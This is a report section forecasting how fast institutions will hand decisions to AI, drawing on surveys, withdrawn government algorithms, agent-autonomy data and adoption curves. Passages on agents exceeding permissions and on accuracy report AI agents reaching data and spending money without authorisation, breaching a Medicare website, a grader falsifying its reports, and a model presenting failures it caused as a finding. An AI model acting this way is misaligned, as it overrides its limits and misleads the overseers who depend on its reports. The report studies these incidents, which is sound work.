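Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, loan, college place or parole, or which patients are treated first. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted AI kept out entirely. 34% would let it assist with hiring, and 26% with parole.

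Greater familiarity with AI doesn't seem to have made people much more willing to let it make decisions. The share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in 2026. Yet the 2026 answers look much like the 2025 results for one state in Rutgers' *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey*, in which 7% to 9% would let AI make the final decisions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. But fewer people now think AI is worse than a person at driving or giving medical advice, while opinion of its hiring recommendations has barely changed.

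The opposition in these survey answers may not lead people to refuse machine decisions. Most decisions on small loans are already automatic, and there is no sign that nine in ten Americans refuse to apply. Many may not think of a credit score as AI, or may not know that nobody reads their application.

### Three systems that governments withdrew

Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused at least 26,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. From 2013 officials used a risk model to help choose which applications to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials often had no information about why the model had flagged a family. They also demanded the whole benefit back for small errors, which ruined many families. This practice came from a harsh reading of the law rather than from the model. The authority stopped using the model in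 2020, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported no income and claimed benefits. Unless she could prove otherwise, the government billed her for the benefits it calculated she had been overpaid. The government raised about A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people before abandoning the method in November 2019, while it was losing a court case. A royal commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

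When England cancelled its 2020 exams because of Covid, teachers predicted and ranked their pupils' results, and the exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the predictions based on each school's past results. On 13 August, pupils learned that the algorithm had lowered about 39% of the A-level grades their teachers had predicted. A brilliant pupil at a school with poor past results had little chance of a top grade. Pupils protested, and four days later the government let them keep the teacher's grade if it was higher.

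The Dutch and Australian systems were discriminatory or unlawful, so their collapse doesn't show that people reject accurate machines. The English case comes closer to showing this, because the teachers' grades were too generous overall. About 25% of A-level grades were A or above in 2019, and the switch to teachers' grades raised this to about 38%. The clearest case, which Huq mentions, is from Flint, Michigan. In 2018, the city dropped a very effective program for finding dangerous water pipes, under pressure from residents who wanted crews to check every house. The share of digs that found lead fell from about 70% to 15%. The city went back to the program in 2019 after a legal settlement.

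None of these reversals ended automation for long. England used teachers' grades again in 2021, then returned to exams, with statistics helping to set grade boundaries as before. Australia now fills in many claimants' earnings from payroll data that employers submit electronically, which automates more of the process than Robodebt did but uses the right figures. The Netherlands set up a public register of algorithms and an algorithm watchdog. Yet until 2023 its student-finance agency kept using a risk score to choose which students to investigate for fraud. The government later apologised because that score had also indirectly discriminated.

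How quickly each government backed down seems to have depended on who was harmed and how visibly. English pupils all got their results on the same morning and had angry parents, teachers and universities on their side. Benefit claimants received separate letters accusing them of owing money, and it took them years to show that the system was at fault.

### Limits from courts and politicians

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to charges involving a car that police had linked to a drive-by shooting. At sentencing, the judge cited his high score from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, and gave him six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the company kept its formula secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but required reports containing a score to include warnings about the formula's secrecy and doubts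 about its fairness to minorities. Judges must also explain which other factors support the sentence, and they can't treat the score as "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community.

The ruling bars judges from basing a sentence on a score alone, but a judge who relies heavily on the score can nearly always find other factors to cite. The ruling may have changed few sentences, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find in a review that AI advice has had little or no effect on bail and sentencing decisions.

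Politicians and religious leaders have recently asked for limits that are broader but vaguer. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in his office's statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A government could let AI decide most benefit claims and still say it met that standard, as long as ministers could switch the AI off. In October Pope Leo XIV said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. If applied strictly, this would rule out Louisiana's automatic bar on parole hearings, but it would not cover hiring or lending.

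### Machines people choose and machines imposed on them

Many people choose a machine when they can. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% of American adults use chatbots for health information. A quarter use them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Even among people more worried than excited about AI, 21% use chatbots for health. In *Voice AI in Firms*, most applicants offered a choice of interviewer picked the AI. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the law professor Cary Coglianese writes that eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and that customers who use the system are more inclined to return than those who never have a dispute. Coglianese thinks people may eventually demand machine decisions from governments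 that now keep them waiting for years.

These examples show that public reluctance is a weak barrier to voluntary use, but not all of them involve a transfer of authority. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer, and an eBay dispute is usually about a small sum. Still, a person who stays home because a chatbot told her not to worry has let it make an important decision, and no regulator or hospital had to approve that.

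Benefit claimants and prisoners can't go elsewhere, and they may not know that a machine is involved in decisions about them. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that 93% of 3,513 British residents surveyed had heard of driverless cars, but only 18% knew about the use of AI in welfare benefits. In the United States, at least eight in ten adults want their doctor's office to tell them when AI analyses scans or diagnoses conditions (Pew Research Center, 2026). Wider disclosure could provoke open conflict over some of these hidden uses. Regulation could reduce such conflict, since 72% of the British respondents said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025).

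When people have no choice about being subject to machine decisions, public resistance is strongest if the switch to unreviewed decisions is sudden and public and hurts many people who can organise. It is weak if the change is gradual, the people affected have little political influence, and an official still signs each decision. A benefits agency would probably meet more resistance if it announced that AI would decide claims than if it kept raising its officers' caseloads until they had no time to question the AI's recommendations.

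## Whether the old record applies to general-purpose AI

Each tool in the historical record did one job, such as Burgess's score for parole or Loan Prospector for mortgages. General-purpose AI can attempt both jobs, so critics of Narayanan and Kapoor's slow forecast think the old adoption lags are a poor guide. They are partly right, because general-purpose AI avoids several obstacles that held the earlier tools back. But its accuracy is harder to prove, and most of what people had handed to it by late 2026 was work they could undo.

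### What changes when the system reads the file

The arithmetic in the old formulas was always easy, and most of the work was in preparing the facts. Illinois researchers sometimes spent days putting one prisoner's file in order, and MYCIN's users spent half an hour typing. A language model can read the letters and case notes as they are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so a 45,000-word file is about 60,000 tokens. Reading it and writing 5,000 tokens of analysis costs 68 cents, or $6.80 if done ten times. An employee on $45 an hour who spends 20 minutes on the file costs $15.

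*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) objects that Fable 5.2 already costs more than many tasks can justify. That may be true of a one-page claim form, which a cheaper model could handle, but it is hardly true of a decision about someone's liberty or health.

An institution can use one general-purpose AI system for many kinds of decision, so starting to use it takes much less work than building a separate formula for each. But showing that the system works for each kind of decision takes no less work than it did with the old formulas. Under the *Griggs* rule, an employer who uses one model to fill forty kinds of job may still need forty studies.

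A model can also write the reasons that lenders and many public bodies must give for a refusal. This saves paperwork, but the reasons are weak protection in court if nobody can show that the decision was based on them.

AI agents can carry out a decision as well as recommend it, whereas an official still had to order a prisoner's release after seeing a parole score. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra model as able to fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75. That is fast progress, but failing more than a quarter of the time is still too often for office paperwork.

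The biggest difference from the past may be that individuals can start using AI without asking anyone. No parole officer in 1935 could have compiled a prediction table on her own. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors. A law student working for one judge and a clerk working for the other had used AI to help prepare them. The student had used ChatGPT against the judge's policy. Neither court had bought a tool or changed a rule. This kind of use avoids the budgets, committees and professional objections that delayed the earlier tools. It can shift real authority, meaning effective control over a decision, but not formal authority, because the judge still signs the ruling.

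### What people have handed over

Official statistics show firms taking up AI quickly from a low base. Eurostat found that 8% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Among large firms, the 2025 figure was 55%. The US Census Bureau's figure rose from under 4% of firms in September 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. It then jumped to roughly 17% by the end of that year, largely because the bureau began asking about AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services. None of these figures measures how much decision authority firms have handed to AI.

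The best data on authority come from Anthropic, which sells agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. By default the user must approve each action, but she can switch to approving everything automatically and step in only when something goes wrong. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. In this report's terms, the experienced users had moved from advisory use to default use, and all of them had signed up within roughly the previous five months. Part of the rise may be due to selection, because people who reach 750 sessions are unusually keen and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

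The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that the experienced users were watching the agent, but acknowledges that they may have been attempting harder tasks.

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The growth was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users were gradually making more use of what the models could already do. Among the company's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times a person stepped in during a session fell from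 5.4 to 3.3. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Claude made these classifications, and checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true level is probably lower. However, a customer's staff may review the results later, where Anthropic can't see them. At the 0.8% rate, an agent that takes 125 actions per job would average one irreversible action per job.

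Nearly half of those actions were software engineering, which limits what we can infer about courts or hospitals. A programmer can test the code, restore yesterday's version if it fails, and bear the loss herself. Much the same conditions let lenders automate small loans. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort, which could slow the growth of trust.

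Surveys of other companies' agents show closer supervision. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Melissa Pan and a mostly academic team, surveyed 306 people who build agents and found that 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring such systems, surveyed technology executives and reported in early 2026 that people still verified 69% of agents' decisions. The company profits if executives worry about oversight, and executives may not know how carefully their staff verify decisions, so the 69% may include cursory checks.

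Consumers have given some agents more freedom. By late 2026, OpenAI and Meta both offered personal agents that can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. A bad purchase can be expensive and a sent email can't be taken back, but the user chose the agent and mostly risks her own money. Letting a machine decide whether someone else keeps a job is a much bigger step.

In one experiment that did go that far, Andon Labs, a research startup, put a version of Claude in charge of a San Francisco shop with human employees. Claude fired one of them for being late to 17 of 23 shifts, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), which summarises a report in *Time*. Claude was slow to act because the employee handbook had dropped out of its working memory. Most managers would have made the same decision, probably sooner. Outside experiments,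 much less authority over people has passed to AI. Doctors were still checking the AI's output in Utah's prescription pilot in mid-2026, and recruiters still made the offers after AI interviews in the Philippines.

### Why accuracy is harder to prove

Meehl's comparisons worked because the outcome came from a short list and everyone could count the errors. Much of what agents do has no short list of possible outcomes. Surge AI, which sells data to AI developers, tested agents on tax work in *DAYJOB* (2026). In one example, a woman who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that the seller must have lived in the home for two of the previous five years, so she would lose the tax break if the sale was delayed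 past August 2027. An examiner who checked only the answer to her question would have missed this omission.

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 of its own staff's tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

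In mid-November, after newer models had replaced both leaders, Hong (2026) reported a further round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none of the six models met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of ability. An institution therefore can't rely on a model's overall ranking to predict how the model will do on the institution's own cases.

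Averages like these also overstate how often the models complete a whole task. EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* reports a company's own test of 49 models on sales work. Most of the leading models scored 85% to 91% on average but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. A similar gap would arise if a task had ten requirements and a model met each one 89% of the time, independently of the others, because it would then meet all ten only 31% of the time.

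None of this shows that a language model would predict parole violations better than a parole board. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, and a forecast from a file is fairly well defined. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. Epoch is a small organisation with no regulator and can easily spot a bad chart, and it started handing over the task almost as soon as a model could do it. But an agent that replaces a case worker has to do the open-ended parts of the job too, and the savings that supposedly set AI apart from the old formulas depend on it doing so.

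The failures of general-purpose AI are also harder to anticipate. A regression used to score prisoners can get a score wrong, but it can't make up a legal precedent as a general-purpose system can. Fortune (2026) mentions two error-ridden reports that the consultancy Deloitte produced for governments in Australia and Canada. The Australian report, on a system of automated penalties for welfare recipients, quoted a passage from the Robodebt court case that the judge never wrote.

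A language model is closer to Meehl's clinician than to his formula in that it weighs the facts without an explicit rule and can give different answers when asked about the same file twice. Grove and Meehl thought inconsistency was the main reason experts lost to formulas, and the 136 studies they drew on tested fixed rules. Those results therefore can't be assumed to hold for language models, which have to be tested separately on each kind of decision.

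### What it costs to keep checking

When new versions of a model come out often, checking each one can use up much of the time the AI saves. Suppose a benefits agency decides 25,000 cases a year and each takes an employee 20 minutes, for a total of about 8,300 hours. Before letting AI decide alone, the agency wants to be 95% sure that fewer than one decision in 1,000 is seriously wrong. To be that sure, it has to check about 3,000 decisions carefully and find no serious errors, which takes 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. If the supplier replaces the model every three months and the agency repeats the check each time, checking takes 4,000 hours a year, nearly half the time the AI saved.

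An agency with ten times as many cases would spend the same 4,000 hours on checking and lose only about 5%. Handing over a decision can therefore be worthwhile for a large institution but not for a small one, unless small institutions share the work of checking. Lenders in effect shared that work when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac each tested one underwriting program for thousands of them.

The agency could instead keep the old version for as long as the supplier allows. Hospitals did this with risk scores that went unrevised for decades, but doing so now means giving up very large improvements. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with a difficult strategy game to winning more than 90% of runs at its easiest level. Progress this fast is also a reason to put off buying anything. For parole, money cannot solve the problem, because the supplier will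 have replaced the model several times before the board learns how the first parolees did.

### Agents that exceed their permissions

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents did something their developers hadn't authorised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI often didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In some cases an agent obtained information it had no permission to see, and in one an agent spent money without permission. In another, an automated grader that OpenAI relied on to mark other models' work falsified its own reports.

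In one of the June cases, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website with Medicare statistics during a test that involved research into public spending on medicines. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no sign it had reached patients' details (Mitchell, 2026, *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*).

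Calculating a failure rate from the nineteen cases would require knowing how many times OpenAI ran its agents, which must be an enormous number. Many of the cases also occurred during the company's own training and tests rather than in use by customers. The late discovery is more worrying for anyone thinking of handing over decisions, because if the developer can overlook such behaviour for months with full access to the records, a benefits office probably won't notice it sooner.

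So far these cases have led to tighter limits on AI in development than on AI products. Forlini reports that OpenAI has stopped its models from reaching the live internet during training and evaluation, and has extended its monitoring. But it kept selling its personal agent, and Fortune reported in December that OpenAI had made the agent available on a cheaper subscription. Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator in response to the Medicare breach, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government also wants "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and new laws from 2027 may make companies report such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). These plans target the companies that build AI. A government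 agency could still let AI decide its cases, though it may now find it harder to win public support.

### Whether a person still improves the result

Institutions usually respond to unreliable AI by adding a person. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether that works, using 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. That is a demanding comparison, since an institution may not know in advance which one is better.

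The average conceals two opposite effects. Where the person was better than the AI, combining them improved on the person by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. Two of the experiments in the analysis, and a later one in medicine, show the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
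| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Listing the right diagnosis among ten | 34% | 59% | 52% |

The last row comes from a 2025 study by Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google, which used 302 difficult cases from a medical journal. Google was testing its own model, and the written cases suited the model, but the result agrees with the others. People can usually tell when to ignore the machine if they are good at the task, but not if the machine is better at it than they are.

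Better AI also leaves a reviewer less to correct. Suppose she catches half of the machine's errors but wrongly overturns 1% of its correct decisions. If the machine is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases, she corrects 250 errors and introduces 95. If it is wrong in 1%, she corrects 50 and introduces 99. With these figures, she introduces more errors than she corrects once the machine's error rate falls below about 2%. She could still be worth keeping if the errors she corrects are much worse than the ones she introduces, as they might be with an agent that can spend money or delete records.

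A better way to use people is to have them judge each case separately from the AI and then combine the answers, though this saves less of their time. Nikolas Zöller and colleagues (2025) used a fixed rule to combine diagnoses that doctors and language models had made separately for 2,133 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different mistakes. Very few of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues found divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Most showed the person the AI's answer and let her decide, which is also what most institutions do.

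### Which parts of the old record still apply

The institutional reasons for delay apply almost unchanged to general-purpose AI. A parole board fears blame for a murder whether the recommendation came from Burgess's table or a language model, and a hospital that couldn't collect the savings from a better diagnosis still can't. The 2026 data on coding agents fit this part of the record well. Programmers loosened their control within months where they could see errors quickly and bore the consequences themselves, much as lenders did more slowly with small loans.

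The long delays before anyone used the tools at all are a much poorer guide to general-purpose AI. Much of that time went on preparing files, building a separate formula for each purpose and persuading busy people to type, and general-purpose AI removes most of this work. Its advice should therefore reach parole officers, doctors and case workers far sooner than the formulas did, often before their employers have approved it. Formal authority can't be handed over this way, because an agency has to decide to stop reviewing its cases, but reviewers who rely on the advice can give up real authority without any such decision.

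The evidence that formulas match or beat experts applies to a language model only if somebody has tested it on the decision in question. To avoid needing that test, an institution could have the model fill in a fixed list of items from the file, such as earlier convictions or signs of a stable home, then let a tested formula combine them, as the 1941 electroshock scale combined psychiatrists' impressions. Staff would need to check only whether the model had filled in the items correctly, which they can do in days, and the formula would stay the same when the supplier changed the model. But somebody would again have to build and validate a formula for every kind of decision, and general-purpose AI appealed to institutions in large part because it spared them that work.

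## An estimate of the pace

Mortgage lenders took about eight years to go from good evidence for automated underwriting to majority use, while parole boards took more than sixty years to do the same with risk scores. That range is too wide to apply directly to AI. A usable forecast must also account for how fast tools spread, what share of users let them decide, and how AI differs. The probabilities at the end are this report's own estimates and depend on judgment as well as arithmetic.

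### How long each tool took

| Decision | First good evidence | First use | Use by half | Unreviewed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 1928 | 1932–33 | About 1992 | Since 2024 in Louisiana, only to refuse hearings |
| Diagnosing abdominal pain | 1971 | 1971, in a trial | Never | Never |
| Hiring by formula | 1954 | Tests common by the 1960s | Not by 2013 | Rejections only, by 2021 |
| Consumer credit | 1941 | Late 1950s | By the end of the 1970s | Routine now, start date unclear |
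| Mortgages | 1992 | 1995 | 2000 | Partly, since 1995 |
| Trading shares | No comparable study | Before 2005 | By 2010 | From the start |

Excluding trading, the time from evidence that a tool worked to its use by half of its possible users was eight years for mortgages, just under 40 for consumer credit and about 64 for parole. Hospitals had not reached that point with the abdominal-pain program after 55 years, nor had employers with formulas after 59. The median of the five is therefore at least 55 years. Someone with only these cases to go on would expect a tool proved in 2026 to reach half its possible users no earlier than about 2081.

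The parole date comes from surveys of parole boards. *The Continuing Leverage of Releasing Authorities* (Ruhland, Rhine and colleagues, 2016) reports that 48% of boards used a risk tool in 1991, 73% in 2008 and 90% (36 of 40) in 2015. Harcourt counted 28 states using one in 2004, or 56% of all states. But twelve states no longer used parole for new cases, according to *History, Race, and Prediction* (Gross, 2008). If all 28 were among the other 38, the share would be 74%, close to the 2008 survey figure.

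Some of the tools in these counts were not actuarial in the strict sense. The NIC Information Center's *Use of Risk Assessments for Parole Release Consideration* (2001) lists a Massachusetts tool that was neither validated nor based on actuarial research, and a New Jersey tool that had not been validated on the state's own prisoners.

### Fitting an adoption curve

New tools usually spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again when only the reluctant are left. The logistic curve describes this pattern:

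*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *s* is the share of institutions using the tool in year *t*, *m* is the year when half of them use it, and *k* sets the speed. Rearranging gives ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = *k*(*t* − *m*), which is a straight line, so two dated counts are enough to find *k* and *m*.

Two of 50 states, or 4%, used statistical prediction for parole in 1961, and 90% of parole boards did in 2015. The log-odds are ln(0.04/0.96) = −3.18 and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. They differ by 5.38 over 54 years, so the growth rate *k* is about 0.10 a year and the midpoint *m* is 1993. Going from 10% to 90% takes 2 ln 9/*k*, or about 44 years. The curve predicts 45% for 1991 and 82% for 2008, while boards reported 48% and 73% in two surveys not used to fit it.

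Parole guidelines, which about 25 jurisdictions had by 1996, give nearly the same estimate (*k* of 0.09 and 48 years from 10% to 90%). The match is partly luck, because guidelines are a poor proxy for risk scores. In 2015 only 17 of 39 boards used guidelines, while more than twice as many used a risk tool.

The curve also doesn't account for anyone giving up a tool. Illinois, California and the US Parole Commission had been among the first to use one, but in 2015 they were three of the four boards without one. Illinois and the federal government had abolished parole for new offenders decades earlier, so their boards had few cases left.

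Automated mortgage underwriting spread about four times as fast. The share of loans going through the automated programs rose from just under 25% in early 1997 to 56% in 2000. That rise, over about three and a half years, implies a *k* of roughly 0.4, or about 11 years to go from 10% to 90%. The same curve predicts a share of almost 100% by 2023, but the actual share was about two-thirds. If two-thirds is the ceiling, the programs went from 10% to 90% of it in about seven years and then stopped spreading. A forecast for AI also needs a ceiling, since some cases may stay with people indefinitely.

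Mammography software was used on 5% of mammograms in 2003 and 83% in 2012. That is a *k* of 0.5, slightly higher than the uncapped mortgage curve's. The software spread this fast without finding more cancers, so better AI doesn't by itself justify a higher *k*.

### From use to authority

By 2015 nine in ten parole boards used a risk assessment tool, but the tool didn't decide their cases. Ruhland and colleagues asked 29 board chairs to rank 17 factors in release decisions. The chairs ranked the offence and the criminal record highest, and put risk assessments in a second group with behaviour in prison. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan also find that decision-makers in criminal justice often use such tools inconsistently.

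The share of decisions that has passed to machines is *s* × *u*, where *u* is the share of adopters' decisions that take effect unreviewed. In parole, Louisiana's is the only board known to let a score settle cases without review. If the score settled every case there, *u* would be about 3% (one board in 36), and *s* × *u* would be 90% × 3%, or under 3%. The score settles only refusals, and only for some prisoners, so the estimate is lower still.

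The share of institutions that use AI and the share of those users' decisions that go unreviewed can move at very different speeds. To illustrate with invented dates, suppose half of benefits agencies use AI advice by 2028 (the mortgage speed), but adopters don't let it make half of their decisions without review until 2045 (the parole speed).

| Year | Agencies using AI (*s*) | Their decisions left unreviewed (*u*) | All decisions handed over (*s* × *u*) |
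|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 69% | 18% | 13% |
| 2035 | 94% | 27% | 25% |
| 2045 | Almost 100% | 50% | 50% |

A survey of AI use in 2035 would suggest that the handover was nearly complete, even though people would still be reviewing three-quarters of the decisions. After that, *s* has almost no room to rise, so any further handover has to come from a rise in *u*. There is plenty of data on *s* but very little on *u*, so the estimates of *u* are the weakest part of any forecast.

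### Why the old lags may mislead

People study parole prediction and the abdominal-pain program partly because institutions ignored them for so long. Tools that went straight into use attract less attention. Banks' software, for example, blocks suspicious card payments within seconds, and few people think of this as a decision taken away from bank staff. A representative sample of all decision tools would probably show shorter lags before adoption.

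The lags also start from the first good evidence, which was sometimes weak. Burgess's score made only about 15% fewer errors than predicting success for everyone, and parole boards had good reasons to doubt the tables that followed. Measured from the federal board's trial in 1971 and 1972, the lag until half the boards had a risk tool is about 20 years rather than 64. There is a stronger case that the abdominal-pain program was unfairly ignored, but much of its benefit came from a paper form.

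Both biases make the record look too slow, but a third makes it look too fast. Institutions sometimes drop a tool after adopting it, as American employers did with tests after *Griggs*, and a table of first dates doesn't show these reversals. The record also has only five lags, two of them unfinished and four of them American, so one more case could move the middle value by nearly a decade.

### Adjusting for AI

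Lower costs should mainly raise *s*. A language model reads the existing file and works on many kinds of cases, so AI advice could spread at the speed seen in mortgages even in places that took decades to adopt earlier tools. The effect on *u* is smaller because removing a reviewer saves little once she spends only a minute on each case.

Competition can raise both shares, but the record doesn't support a fixed multiplier, since credit scoring took decades to spread even among competing lenders. The adjustment for competition should be large only where a mistake quickly costs the decision-maker money and immediately benefits a rival, which is true of few public decisions.

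Liability could slow a handover or make one easier. Utah's deal with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments, is an example of the second. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Such a deal lets a well-insured company enter medicine without relying on individual doctors to take the risk. Driverless taxi companies accepted a similar bargain.

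The estimates below are lower for parole and benefits than for hiring because public consent matters most when elected officials have to act. Fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide parole by itself, and a legislator who proposed it would gain little. An employer can stop reviewing its software's choices without a vote, and most applicants would never know.

### What forecasters expect

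In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked technology experts whether AI systems in 2035 would be designed to let people easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) reports that 56% of the 540 respondents said no and 44% said yes.

That result is weak evidence about institutions. Elon University calls the exercise nonscientific, because the respondents were whoever chose to answer. The question also covers everything from search results to medical treatment, so someone could answer no because of social media feeds and still expect judges to keep deciding cases. One respondent, J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University, thought the real issue in 2035 would be "which humans are in control". Cigna fits that view, because the managers who wrote the list had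 the authority.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks experts more precise questions. The median forecast among its 339 experts was that AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level when they were surveyed (Tetlock and Karger, 2025). This is a forecast of *s*, since the worker may still make every decision.

The panel's forecast for driverless cars comes closer to measuring authority. The median expert predicted that they would make 20% of American rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the public predicted 12% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). On the logistic curve, the experts' figures imply a *k* of about 0.75, nearly twice the speed for mortgages and more than seven times the speed for parole. That share would have to grow 74-fold in six years, doubling about once a year.

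The panel has recently been too cautious about AI's abilities. In April and May 2026, it forecast the length of the software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks, 2030, already looks too late.

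The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the forecast was a 25% chance that this happens by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039.

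These forecasts don't predict when an agency will stop reviewing its cases. The panel's experts are also more likely than the public to expect AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years (58% compared with 37%). If the experts are right, that could delay a formal handover, because people using AI would seem good enough at these decisions to keep making them.

### Six milestones

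The milestones below cover liberty, health, jobs, money and safety, and an outsider could check each one. The taxi milestone is a share of trips. The others require a formal change in who decides, so they aren't met if human reviewers must still sign off, even when those reviewers sign without reading. The list omits small loans because lenders already decide most of them automatically.

The estimates combine two cases. In the slow case, institutions hand over authority at about the pace seen in parole. In the quick case, they do so at the pace seen in mortgage lending or faster, because AI has become much more reliable or because rivals force them to. The table gives the chance, in each case, of reaching each milestone by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2045. These inputs are judgments, except the slow-case figures for parole, which come from a formula explained below.

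| Milestone | Slow case | Quick case |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions: ten US states allow AI to issue a first prescription for a new condition without clinician review (temporary waivers count) | 1%, 5%, 30% | 5%, 55%, 90% |
| Parole: one US state releases prisoners because of a risk score or AI assessment, with no official reviewing the case | 4%, 8%, 16% | 10%, 30%, 65% |
| Breast screening: a public programme in Europe routinely clears some mammograms with no human reader | 5%, 25%, 60% | 15%, 75%, 90% |
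| Hiring: 25 of the 500 largest US companies let AI choose among competing applicants for some jobs, with no person reviewing the choice | 5%, 20%, 45% | 25%, 70%, 95% |
| Benefits: five US states let AI rule on disputed unemployment claims without a referee's signature | 1%, 4%, 15% | 7%, 35%, 75% |
| Taxis: driverless cars provide 20% of US rideshare trips | 20%, 60%, 90% | 50%, 90%, 98% |

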